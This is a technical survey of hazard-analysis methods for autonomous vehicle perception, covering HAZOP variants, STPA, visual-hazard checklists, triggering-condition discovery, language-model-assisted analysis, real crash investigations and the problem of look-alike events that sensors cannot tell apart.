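A system may misinterpret camera data because somebody mislabelled the training images months earlier. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) extend HAZOP to cover such causes. Their method, HILLS, has three levels: the whole system, the machine-learning lifecycle (from data collection to deployment) and the inside of the network. The team carries out a HAZOP at each level, then tries to connect the results.

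They tried it on an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer into it. A camera supplies images, a neural network detects and locates objects in them, and other software plans a path.

- At the system level, the team applied "No" to the vehicle's action. A vehicle that does nothing drifts with the current and may enter an unsafe area. One cause is a camera that sends no data, and an acoustic guidance system could serve as a backup.
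- At the lifecycle level, "Wrong label" leads to low accuracy. The cause is human error in labelling, and the remedy is to check the labels. The team also considered attackers who contaminate the training data.
- Inside the network, "Wrong extracting" means that the network loses information from the image. One cause is a badly configured pooling layer, which is a layer that condenses the image.

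HILLS adds five guidewords for the two lower levels: Wrong, Invalid, Incomplete, Perturbed (an attacker has altered the data) and Incapable (nobody can label some of the data). Qi, Conmy and colleagues call the problems at these levels "latent hazards", because they can harm someone only through the behaviour of the whole system.

The connections between levels are the weakest part of the method. Qi, Conmy and colleagues propose linking deviations that share a guideword, such as "no action" and "no localisation". But they concede that choosing guidewords is subjective, and the link is lost if two experts describe the same problem in different words. They also sketch a network of probabilities, with made-up numbers. Without real numbers, a team cannot tell how many wrong labels would send the vehicle off course. One of their remedies is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects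 above a threshold "X", which they do not specify.

They assume that remedies at the system level are easier than those at lower levels, so a team may stop its analysis before examining the inside of the network. This seems sensible for safety, because an acoustic backup helps the vehicle find the dock whether the camera network suffers from bad labels or a bad pooling layer.

### STPA and unsafe control actions

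System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the system's actions instead of its data. It grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. As Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, summarise her view, most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin when parts that each work as designed interact unsafely. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four steps:

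1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. It turns each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. It draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. Controllers can be software or people.
3. For each control action, it asks whether a hazard could arise if the action were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early. The dangerous cases are unsafe control actions.
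4. It works out why each unsafe control action might occur, and changes the controls or adds new ones.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divides a complete description of an unsafe control action into five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, the emergency braking software (controller) does not provide (type) a brake command (action) when a pedestrian is in the car's path (context), so the car keeps moving toward the pedestrian (hazard).

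This analysis treats perception as feedback to the braking software, so the team usually identifies perception errors in the fourth step. Qi, Zhao and colleagues used an expert analysis of emergency braking that ended after the third step, so it identified late braking as unsafe but not the perception errors that would cause it.

Suppose three teams use different methods to analyse Smith and colleagues' example of a car that follows old lane markings. A HAZOP team that applies the guide word "Other than" to the markings finds that the component may report the old ones. A HILLS team may find that annotators labelled old markings as valid lanes. An STPA team also looks at the driver, and may find that the system hands back the steering when it loses the lane, while the driver still believes the car is steering itself. The HAZOP would miss this problem, because every report from the camera could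 be correct. STPA is less specific about perception, since many errors in the world model lead to the same "incorrect steering".

Molloy and McDermid see value in STPA for the whole vehicle but prefer HAZOP for sensing, where information flows matter most. They have also found STPA limited when a driver and a system share control, though they say analysts can extend it. The methods work well together because analysts can use STPA to identify which reports matter, the guidewords to identify how each report can be wrong, and HILLS to trace some of those errors to the training process.

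### Using language models to do the analysis

All three methods are slow and repetitive, and researchers have tried giving some of the work to language models. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. It helped them identify 20 groups with a stake in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The researchers say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without the model. But the app has no perception component. Their position paper offers the analysis as an illustration and does not compare it with a list made by experts.

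Many of the hazard scenarios that large language models generate are wrong. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same piping diagram and prompt. The models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The models also favoured procedural safeguards over other kinds of protection.

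*SAFARI* presents 3,000 cases from real car projects and tests nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. All the cases concern a car that produces drive force when it should not, so the results are not direct evidence about perception. The models nearly always identified the people at risk correctly, but they were much worse at matching the experts' account of how the accident unfolds, with a best score of 0.2 out of 1.

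They also rated risk under ISO 26262 poorly. The best score for assigning the safety level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that counts rare and common levels equally. A handful of simple rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. In one case, a car at 40 km/h was already slowing down for a person crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts assigned level B, the second-lowest of the four, but the model assigned D, the highest, because it underestimated the driver's chance of avoiding the person.

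Underrating a risk is worse, and the models did this more often when asked to write out their reasoning. Among cases to which experts had assigned a safety level, the share that the models rated as needing none rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

Language models may be better at hazard analysis when experts work with them. Qi, Zhao and colleagues found ChatGPT unreliable by itself but thought that experts might do better through repeated exchanges with it than alone. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA unaided and found weaknesses in both, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive.

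Software around the model can prevent some omissions. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of error. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. However, the model writes the list of controllers, so if it leaves out the driver, the tool creates no slots for the driver's actions.

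Engineers can use simulation to check whether scenarios that sound dangerous actually are. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), a scenario written by a language model counts as a triggering condition only if the simulated system violates a safety constraint. This check removes scenarios that cause no violation, but it cannot find dangerous scenarios that the language model did not write. The framework also describes scenes with coarse, symbolic coordinates, which represent dangerous layouts better than glare or poor contrast.

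A language model's draft may also make human reviewers worse at finding hazards. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes four ways this could happen. Reviewers may adopt the draft's categories, check what it contains instead of looking for what it lacks, and doubt any hazard that only they have noticed. Managers may also allow less time for the review because the draft took minutes. Siddique argues that these effects multiply. If each one reduced a reviewer's findings by a fifth (an invented figure), the reviewer would find only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of what they would have found alone.

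Siddique has not tested this theory in an experiment, but the proposed remedies take little effort. The engineers and the model can work separately and then combine their results, or the engineers can finish their own analysis before asking the model to look for gaps.

### Do these methods find the real hazards?

Siddique points out that nobody can confirm before a system enters service that an analysis has found every hazard, because some failures become known only through incidents. Guidewords cover the ways a listed parameter can deviate, but the team has to list the parameters itself. A team that does not list "areas hidden from the car" will not ask what happens when the world model leaves them out.

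Adding parameters and guidewords helps only up to a point. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that HAZOP suffers from a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations or go into too much detail. Molloy and McDermid keep their analysis manageable by examining one type of sensor at a time. They justify this by saying that sensors fail in different ways and that the analysis shows where one sensor could make up for another. They expect many failures to affect several sensors or functions at once, but leave these for later work.

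Two teams may also get different results when they analyze the same system. According to *HAZOP–UML*, success depends greatly on the analysts' ability and how well they work together. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees and considers this legitimate, because each brings different experience. This is a good reason to combine several analyses, but it is a concern for a company that can afford only one, because its list of hazards will depend on who does the analysis.

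There is little evidence on how often engineers agree about hazards. In *SAFARI*, two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries before a senior colleague settled the rest. But they had trained together on the definitions and were reviewing existing analyses, which is much easier than finding the same hazards independently. Agreement is also hard to measure, because two analyses can use different names for the same thing. Tetteh and colleagues' tool at first reported total disagreement between models that had named the same controllers differently. Comparing the models' wording partly solved this, but still gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than comparing meanings. Comparisons between human teams would have the same problem.

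Molloy and McDermid support their guidewords with examples of malfunctions that had already happened, and they chose the guidewords with such malfunctions in mind. The examples show that the guidewords can describe real failures, but they don't show that a team using the guidewords would have predicted those failures. In 2022, Molloy and McDermid were starting to try the method on a small delivery robot in a university building. A stronger test would give teams the design documents of an older system and count how many of its later failures they predicted.

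Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that competent designers would catch such obvious problems anyway, and reply that vehicles already on the road have them. This shows that current practice misses these problems or lets them through, but it doesn't show that a HAZOP would have stopped them. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue more broadly that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially for learned perception and decision-making.

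Molloy and McDermid use an example from aviation to argue that the method could scale to a complete vehicle. Aircraft makers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and add to them when a design is new. For instance, the Airbus A380 has steerable landing-gear wheels, so its list needs an entry for landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way. Car makers could similarly share an analysis of lane keeping, and each could then add the hazards of its own cameras and software.

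## Which conditions in the world cause perception errors?

Suppose a hazard analysis has established that a driverless train's obstacle detector must not miss a person on the track. To choose test images of people, engineers still need to know which conditions make a miss likely, such as a low sun, raindrops on the windscreen or a dark coat against a tunnel wall.

Testers cannot try every possible image, because even a small greyscale image of 640 × 480 pixels can take about 10 to the power 739,811 different forms. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues tried to list the difficult conditions systematically by applying the guidewords of HAZOP to the path light takes through a scene and into a camera.

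### A checklist built on the path of light

Their model applies to any camera task. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as clear air or fog, bounces off objects and reaches the camera (the "observer"). The camera turns the light into digital data, and an algorithm extracts information from the data. Information can get lost at every step.

The researchers divided this path into seven parts and described each part by parameters. The medium, for example, has five: transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. They combined all 52 parameters with 17 guidewords. Seven were the classical guidewords, and the rest concerned space and time, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower". At least three analysts worked on each part, and the exercise took a year.

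The 884 combinations produced 947 entries, because some had no sensible meaning and others had several. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) reports that the full public checklist has 1,470 entries. The examples below are slightly simplified.

| Part | Parameter | Guideword | Condition | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Intensity | More | A light shines more strongly than expected | Overexposure of lit objects |
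| Medium | Particles | Faster | Particles move faster than expected | Blurred streaks that hide the scene |
| Object | Texture | No | A surface has no texture | No points to match between two cameras |
| Objects | Positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | Confusion of one object with the next |
| Camera optics | Aperture | Where else | Reflections between lenses project the outline of the aperture | A report of an object that is not there |
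| Camera electronics | Exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Loss of detail in dark areas |
| Algorithm | Models | Part of | The algorithm's models are incomplete | Wrong detections |

Zendel and colleagues call these entries "visual hazards", using "hazard" more loosely than safety engineers do. Glare, for example, can't injure anyone unless a vehicle responds wrongly to it. In ISO 21448 terms, most entries are potential triggering conditions, but those for the camera and the algorithm describe weaknesses inside the system.

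### Do the listed conditions really cause errors?

Zendel and colleagues tested the checklist on stereo vision, which estimates distances by matching points between the images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to stereo vision and 552 irrelevant, and could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone. They then looked for the 289 relevant entries in three public datasets: two versions of Middlebury, which shows indoor scenes, and KITTI, which was recorded from a car.

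| Dataset | Image pairs | Visual hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Most of the conditions the experts found involved too much light, too little light, surfaces without texture, or objects hiding one another. All three datasets lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together. An algorithm that did well on KITTI had therefore been tested on about a quarter of the conditions the experts considered relevant. Even this fraction overstates the coverage, because the experts had to find only one example of each condition.

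The experts also outlined the affected areas, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms on the images. They counted a pixel as wrong if its match was off by more than two pixels. The error rate in the outlined areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, averaging about 1.6 times over the 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the small size of the areas does not explain the difference.

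The KITTI results varied most, partly because the reference distances came from a laser scanner. Shiny, transparent and very dark surfaces are hard to measure with lasers as well as cameras. The scanner supplied a reference for 46% of the pixels overall but only 37% in the outlined areas, and the researchers could not count errors on the rest. Other tests that check a camera against a lidar may also have the least reference data where the camera is most likely to be wrong.

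This experiment shows that experts with a checklist can recognise difficult areas, but not that the checklist is complete. To test completeness, researchers would have to start from a detector's errors and count how many match an entry in the checklist.

### WildDash: a score for each condition

In *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues built a dataset around the checklist. They collected dashcam videos from around the world and looked for frames that contained at least one visual hazard. They selected 211 road scenes from about 1,800 candidates, then published 70 and kept 141 hidden for a benchmark. They also added a few images from outside the task to test whether an algorithm would flag them as images it could not handle.

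The researchers wanted to score each checklist entry separately, but they had too few images. They also often could not tell what had caused an effect, since blur may come from movement or poor focus. They therefore merged the entries into ten groups, including overexposure, underexposure, particles in the air, and dirt or reflections on the windscreen. Each image received a severity of "none", "low" or "high" for each group. "High" meant that the condition affected large parts of the image or changed the appearance of people or vehicles.

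The task was to give every pixel a class, such as road, person or car. For each class, the score is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the total of correct, missed and wrongly added pixels. The researchers averaged this over the classes to get a mean score *m* for each severity, and defined the impact of a condition as

impact = 1 − min(*m*_low, *m*_high) / max(*m*_none, *m*_low).

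An impact of 0.5 means that the condition halves the score. Four of the groups gave these results for the best of three networks:

| Condition | None | Low | High | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Windscreen dirt and reflections | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 |
| Particles (fog, rain, snow) | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

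The last row does not show that fog is harmless. Zendel and colleagues explain that the group mixed fog and heavy rain with slight snowfall and that performance within it varied widely, so they planned to split it. The other scores also call for some caution, because the hidden benchmark had only 141 road scenes across three severities and one image could show several conditions at once. A tunnel, for instance, is dark, has uniform walls and seldom appears in training data, and any of these could lower the score.

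Unfamiliar scenes lowered scores even more than glare did. A network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset from German and Swiss cities, scored 63.8 on Cityscapes images and 15.4 on the WildDash benchmark. The network in the table, which was trained on a larger and more varied set of images, scored 29.8.

These scores are for networks from 2018. A later version of the dataset, WildDash 2, has over 20 times as many test cases, and its developers trained prototype classifiers to search raw video for visual hazards. Newer work also tests conditions in simulators, where engineers can change one condition and keep the rest constant. Bao, in *Comprehensively Evaluating the Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles Against Hazards*, describes a simulator with 70 such conditions, derived from industrial regulation. Some are adjustable in strength. For example, a tester can raise humidity from 0 to 100%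 in steps of 10. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most damaging settings, searches for combinations that cause errors. It found errors in both of the widely used detectors that Bao tested, YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

Even a finely graded strength may not be enough to describe a condition. *When and How Severely*, a 2026 paper on driving models that combine vision, language and action, found that the amount of noise a model tolerates differs between driving scenarios. The scenarios in which a model tolerated the most noise were not the ones with the fewest severe failures. *When and How Severely* therefore recommends recording, for each scenario, both the noise level at which the model leaves its safe range and how far it then goes wrong.

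### Finding conditions in recorded data

Experts can also start from a detector's errors and work back to the conditions that caused them. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* for a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, recorded mostly on European motorways.

Experts drew a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from conditions to the things they influence. The chance that the detector misses an object depends on whether something hides the object (occlusion), whether the object is cut off at the edge of the view (truncation), and whether there are reflections. Weather affects this chance indirectly, through road conditions and light. The probabilities come from the recordings. To take an invented example, if the detector missed 300 of 1,000 largely hidden objects, the probability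 of missing such an object is 0.3.

The method uses 80% of the data to learn these probabilities and looks for surprises in the rest:

1. For each object, software looks up the probability of what actually happened. A miss of a fully visible car might have a probability of 0.01.
2. It calculates how often the training data contain an outcome at least as improbable. This share is the *p*-value, and the outcome counts as surprising if it is 5% or less.
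3. It flags a scene if more than 5% of the objects in it had surprising outcomes. With 20 objects, two are enough.
4. The experts examine the flagged scenes and try to name a condition that is missing from the diagram.
5. They add the condition, learn the probabilities again and see whether the number of flagged scenes falls.

On average, the method flagged about 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. The team ran it separately for misses, occlusion and reflection.

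| Surprises in | Experts named a new condition | Experts found no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 33 scenes | 29 scenes |
| Occlusion | 65 scenes | 56 scenes |
| Reflection | 13 scenes | 10 scenes |

The experts could suggest a condition in 111 of the 206 scenes (54%). They attributed the rest to chance, although Adee and colleagues acknowledge that these scenes may contain conditions the experts did not recognise. The most common suggestions for misses were dense traffic and vehicle dimensions, each named 20 times. Cars loaded on a trailer were suggested five times. Eight suggestions were errors in the reference labels, so those apparent misses may not have been detector errors.

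Adding traffic density to the diagram reduced the number of flagged scenes by 25% for misses and 50% for occlusion, and the experts accepted it. They rejected the suggestion that it matters whether a vehicle is parked, stopped or moving, because adding this increased the number of flagged scenes by 29%. The difference between motorways and cities remained unresolved because the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from cities.

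Traffic density is not a very surprising finding. Cars on trailers are more interesting, but the team could not test their effect because nobody had labelled them in the data. The method also can't flag a condition that the test vehicle never encountered. Splitting one set of recordings into training and test data does not help, because a condition absent from the recordings is absent from both parts.

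### Generating difficult conditions

Generative models can produce images of conditions that a test vehicle has not encountered. *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (Pasandideh and Rettberg, 2026) starts with 796 images from a small wheeled robot on an indoor-sized track. A language model wrote about 10,000 descriptions of camera faults, bad weather and poor light. An image generator then altered the robot's images to match the descriptions, and another model helped filter out mismatches. This produced a dataset of more than 350,000 images.

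One network learned from normal images to find the centre of the lane. Across 460 test scenarios, its root-mean-square error rose by as much as 99%. In the worst fog scenario, only 31% of its estimates fell within the tighter of two tolerances.

Fog may account for only part of this increase. The network's error was about 0.105 on normal images and 0.209 in the worst scenario, labelled "slight" fog. But even the mildest of the rain, fog and low-light scenarios that Pasandideh and Rettberg report in detail gave an error of 0.180, over 70% above normal. The image generator may therefore have made the images harder for the network simply by redrawing them. A control that redraws each image without adding a fault would separate the two effects.

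Image generators also have the most trouble with rare conditions, which are the ones testers most want. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that the generators perform poorly on these conditions because their training data contain few examples. It also reports that they sometimes produce unrealistic scenes and ignore requested details such as the colour of clothing.

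Other methods generate disturbances or layouts without generating images. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a model to produce sequences of sensor noise that make a simulated car collide at an intersection. In most scenarios, the model caused collisions more often than an older search method did. The results show which measurement errors are dangerous, but engineers still have to find out what weather or lighting would produce them.

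In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, a language model writes layouts of obstacles, and a simulated robot attempts each one 50 times. If the robot succeeds 45 times or fewer, or crashes often, the model writes similar layouts. Otherwise, the model must write a layout that differs from its recent ones. This method found more failures than placing obstacles at random. The robot has only a simple seven-beam lidar, so the experiment mainly tests navigation.

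### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Official investigations show which conditions have contributed to real crashes. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026, the regulator had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. Electrek, a trade news site, reported that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that such an upgrade typically precedes a recall.

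The crashes reviewed in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) happened in ordinary conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla's FSD has software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. In these crashes, the software did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar surroundings in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

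Tesla has updated the software, and its analysis suggested that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes alone can't show how often glare or fog causes an error, because that also depends on how far the cars drove in such conditions without crashing.

The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These distances limit how fast a car can safely drive. If fog reduces the detection distance to 50 metres, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 88 km/h. If the car has to alert a driver who takes another two seconds to brake,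 the limit falls to about 53 km/h, and a later alert would lower it further.

### How far can a checklist go?

Glare and fog were familiar problems long before these crashes, and "more" light than expected is among the simplest entries in CV-HAZOP. Listing a condition does not ensure that a system can cope with it. But a checklist lets a team measure how much it has tested, for example 70% of the relevant entries, and each untested entry is a rough specification for a new test image.

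Test data that covers 100% of the list can still miss conditions that cause errors. Zendel writes that test data can never completely match the open world, and that no definitive dataset exists. One reason is that entries on the list can occur together. The 289 entries relevant to stereo vision form 41,616 pairs and almost 4 million triples. Many of these combinations are impossible or harmless, but an algorithm that can handle a wet road and a low sun separately may fail when the sun reflects off the wet road.

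Very general entries are another problem. For example, CV-HAZOP lists an object "more complex than expected". Almost any strange object fits this description, so the checklist nominally covers them all, but a tester can't tell from it what to photograph. "Expected" is also hard to apply to a learned component, because nobody has written down what counts as expected given its training data.

ISO 21448 accounts for unforeseen conditions by classifying scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* explains that verification deals with the known unsafe scenarios, while validation searches for unknown ones. Once a scenario is discovered, engineers can try to make it safe. Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so a long list of discoveries may mean either that few are left or that there were very many to begin with.

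Engineers can guard against some unlisted conditions by monitoring their effects. For instance, software that measures contrast can slow a train in fog, smoke or a dust storm, even if its developers never thought of dust storms. Such software won't help when the image is sharp but shows an object unlike anything in the training data.

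## What if two events look the same to the sensors?

Two events are indistinguishable when they need different responses but produce sensor data too similar to tell apart. For example, a mannequin in a shop doorway and a customer about to step into the road may look the same in a car's camera images, but the car should brake only for the customer. This can happen even when the images are sharp and show something familiar.

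Robotics researchers have studied this problem as perceptual aliasing since the early 1990s. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) describes it as identical percepts that require different responses. If both events require the same response, confusing them is harmless. For example, a passer-by's reflection in a shop window can look just like a customer standing behind the glass, but a car does not need to brake for either.

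### Where the difference gets lost

A component can confuse two events because the sensor data do not differ between them, or because the model has not learned to use a difference that is there. Sometimes the people who labelled the training images could not tell the events apart, so the model learned from their guesses.

The best-known look-alike is almost certainly an unlearned difference. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* (2021) shows a clip that a Tesla driver posted in July 2021. The car repeatedly mistook the low moon for a yellow traffic light, and the driver complained that it kept trying to slow down. Viewers can tell that the light is the moon because it has no pole or housing and doesn't grow as the car drives towards it. The AI Incident Database links to a report in which owners of the same system say it also misidentified billboards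 and Burger King signs. The cloud that a Tesla displayed as a crossing truck probably has a similar explanation. Molloy and McDermid connect it with pareidolia, the tendency to find patterns that are not there. Training on more moons, signs and clouds should reduce such errors.

Futurism's *Lunar Traffic Law* describes two harder cases, a stop sign printed on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights. The lights on the truck are real traffic lights, so a detector that uses only the pixels around them can't distinguish them from installed ones. It would need the rest of the image, which shows the truck, or later images, which show the lights moving along the road.

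Processing can also discard a difference that the sensor recorded. A lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return. If the pulse bounces off a window, hits a pedestrian and comes back the same way, the lidar places a "ghost" pedestrian behind the glass. *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026) explains that commercial lidars typically output only points in space and their brightness. On a moving vehicle, these points are usually too sparse to identify a ghost from its geometry. The complete returning signal contains more clues, but the lidar normally discards it.

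Labellers also have trouble with more ordinary images. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) show a dim, blurred shape from a street scene that may or may not be a person, and they think nobody could tell from that image alone.

### Errors that training cannot remove

Suppose a sensor reading comes from a real person with probability *p* and from a look-alike the rest of the time. The network receives the same input in both cases, so it must treat them alike. More training examples help it estimate *p* more accurately, but they do not move *p* closer to 0 or 1.

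The lowest error rate that any model could achieve on given data is called the Bayes error. For two classes, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give it as

Err* = E[min{η(*x*), 1 − η(*x*)}],

where η(*x*) is the probability that input *x* belongs to the target class and E is the average over all inputs. If one look-alike in 500 is a person, η is 0.002 for that input and the lowest possible error rate is 0.2%. A component achieves this rate by never reporting a person.

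That would be a terrible policy for a car. The formula treats a needless stop and a collision as equally bad, so engineers have to add the costs. Let *C*_false be the cost of braking for a look-alike and *C*_miss the cost of not braking for a person. Assuming that braking prevents the collision, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, while the expected cost of driving on is *p* × *C*_miss. Braking is the better choice when

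*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

If braking needlessly counts as a loss of 1 and failing to brake for a person as a loss of 1,000, the car should brake when the probability of a person is above 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A look-alike that is a person one time in 500 has a probability of 0.002, so the car should brake. Over 500 encounters, braking every time gives a total loss of 499, and never braking gives 1,000. But 499 of the 500 brakings will be needless, and training cannot remove them because the input looks the same whether or not a person is there.

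The answer depends heavily on how harmful each kind of error is. In the earlier arithmetic for performance targets, half of all misses injured somebody, and so did one in 200 needless emergency stops. If all injuries count the same, a miss is on average only 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, so the threshold rises to about 0.01 and the car should drive on. But pedestrians hit by a car are usually injured more badly than drivers in a rear-end collision, which lowers the threshold again. A team that doesn't write down how harmful it considers each error is still using a threshold, probably without knowing its value.

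The probability *p* is no easier to estimate, because it varies from place to place. A human shape in a shop doorway is more likely to be a person than a human shape high above a motorway. If developers add pictures of mannequins to the training data, the network may also learn a *p* that is too low for real streets.

A network that has to give a single number can hide the ambiguity, because it tends towards the average of the possible answers. If an object is either 10 or 30 metres away, the network may report 20, which is wrong in both cases. *Probabilistic Discriminative Models Address the Tactile Perceptual Aliasing Problem* (Lloyd, Lin and Lepora, 2021) studies robot touch, where physically different contacts can produce the same reading. Ordinary networks predicted accurately only after the researchers removed the sources of ambiguity. A network that outputs a mixture of five probability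 curves, and can therefore represent separate possibilities such as "10 or 30", was more accurate on ambiguous readings and identified them as uncertain. In a car, the planning software could then prepare for the nearer distance.

Estimating the Bayes error from how often people disagree about an image's label can give too high a figure. Ushio and colleagues show this using a public set of 10,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, each labelled by 47 to 63 people. With the task reduced to two classes, the Bayes error calculated from those labels was higher than an existing network's error rate of 0.05%. No network can have an error rate below the true Bayes error, so the estimate was too high. The reference labels had, in effect, come from the images before they were shrunk, while the later labellers saw only the shrunken versions. An image that people cannot label reliably may therefore still contain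 a difference that a network can use.

### Remedies and their price

If two events look the same in the data, engineers can collect other data. Ikeda and colleagues built equipment to extract the complete signal from inside a lidar. For each direction, it recorded up to 700 time steps of about a nanosecond each. They labelled 24,412 frames from ten places with large glass surfaces and trained a network to classify each peak in the signal as object, glass, ghost or noise. Removing the ghosts reduced ghost-induced false detections by a factor of 50.

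This requires a large amount of data that lidar makers rarely provide. A frame covers 512 × 400 directions, so recording 700 time steps for each gives about 143 million values instead of 205,000 distances. Ikeda and colleagues note that more sensitive lidars have a longer range but also pick up more ghosts, so a better sensor can also create look-alikes. Adding a thermal camera would distinguish most mannequins from living people, but it would cost more money and require more computing. It would also have its own look-alikes, because glass reflects body heat.

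Waiting for more images takes less equipment. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early approaches to perceptual aliasing, avoiding the ambiguous situations or giving the machine a short-term memory. With a memory of the last few seconds, the machine can tell the moon from a traffic light. Schwirten and colleagues suggest that tracking could settle whether their blurred shape is a person.

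The car keeps moving while it collects the images for this memory. At 50 km/h and 20 images a second, it travels 7 metres in the time it takes to collect ten more. In Tempe, Uber's car travelled nearly 20 metres during its one-second pause before emergency braking. More images may not help anyway, since a person who stands still for that extra half second looks just as much like a mannequin as before.

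A car can also respond to both events in the same cautious way, for instance by slowing gently while it collects more images. Suppose, using invented figures, that slowing causes 0.1 units of harm when the object is a look-alike and reduces the harm from 1,000 units to 200 when it is a person. Over 500 encounters, one of them with a person, slowing causes about 250 units of harm, half as much as braking hard every time and a quarter as much as driving on.

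Giving both events the same cautious response works only if that response is safe enough for the worse one. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected "potentially untraversable" flood water and continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept it away. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Shallow and deep water can look similar from above, but slowing down is a good response only to shallow water. Stopping at every large puddle would have been safer, but it would strand many taxis in wet weather.

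Waymo responded by narrowing the operational design domain, restricting its cars at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. TTNews (2026) reports that the company also temporarily suspended service in the city. Both measures reduce availability, meaning how much of its job the system can still do.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) proposes a way to find suitable restrictions from data. Their software groups images by conditions, such as clear weather, a city street, daytime and a certain image contrast, and calculates how often the perception component is wrong in each group. A monitor in the car then warns when conditions resemble a group with a high error rate. On their driving data, it increased safety more than other monitors while maintaining availability.

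Such a monitor helps only when look-alikes occur in recognisable conditions, as floods do after heavy rain. It doesn't help with mannequins, which stand in shop windows on clear days too. Restricting access has a different drawback. A fence along a railway keeps most people off the track, so *p* falls for every human shape the detector finds there. If *p* falls below the threshold, a train following the formula will not brake, even for the rare person who climbs the fence. A railway might therefore reasonably refuse to apply the formula to people.

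### When labellers cannot tell

Training and test data need labels, even for images that nobody can interpret. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) finds that people labelling pedestrians disagree most when the figures are distant, the light is poor or people in a crowd hide one another. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) shows reflections on cars, figures on posters and passengers behind bus windows labelled as distant groups of people.

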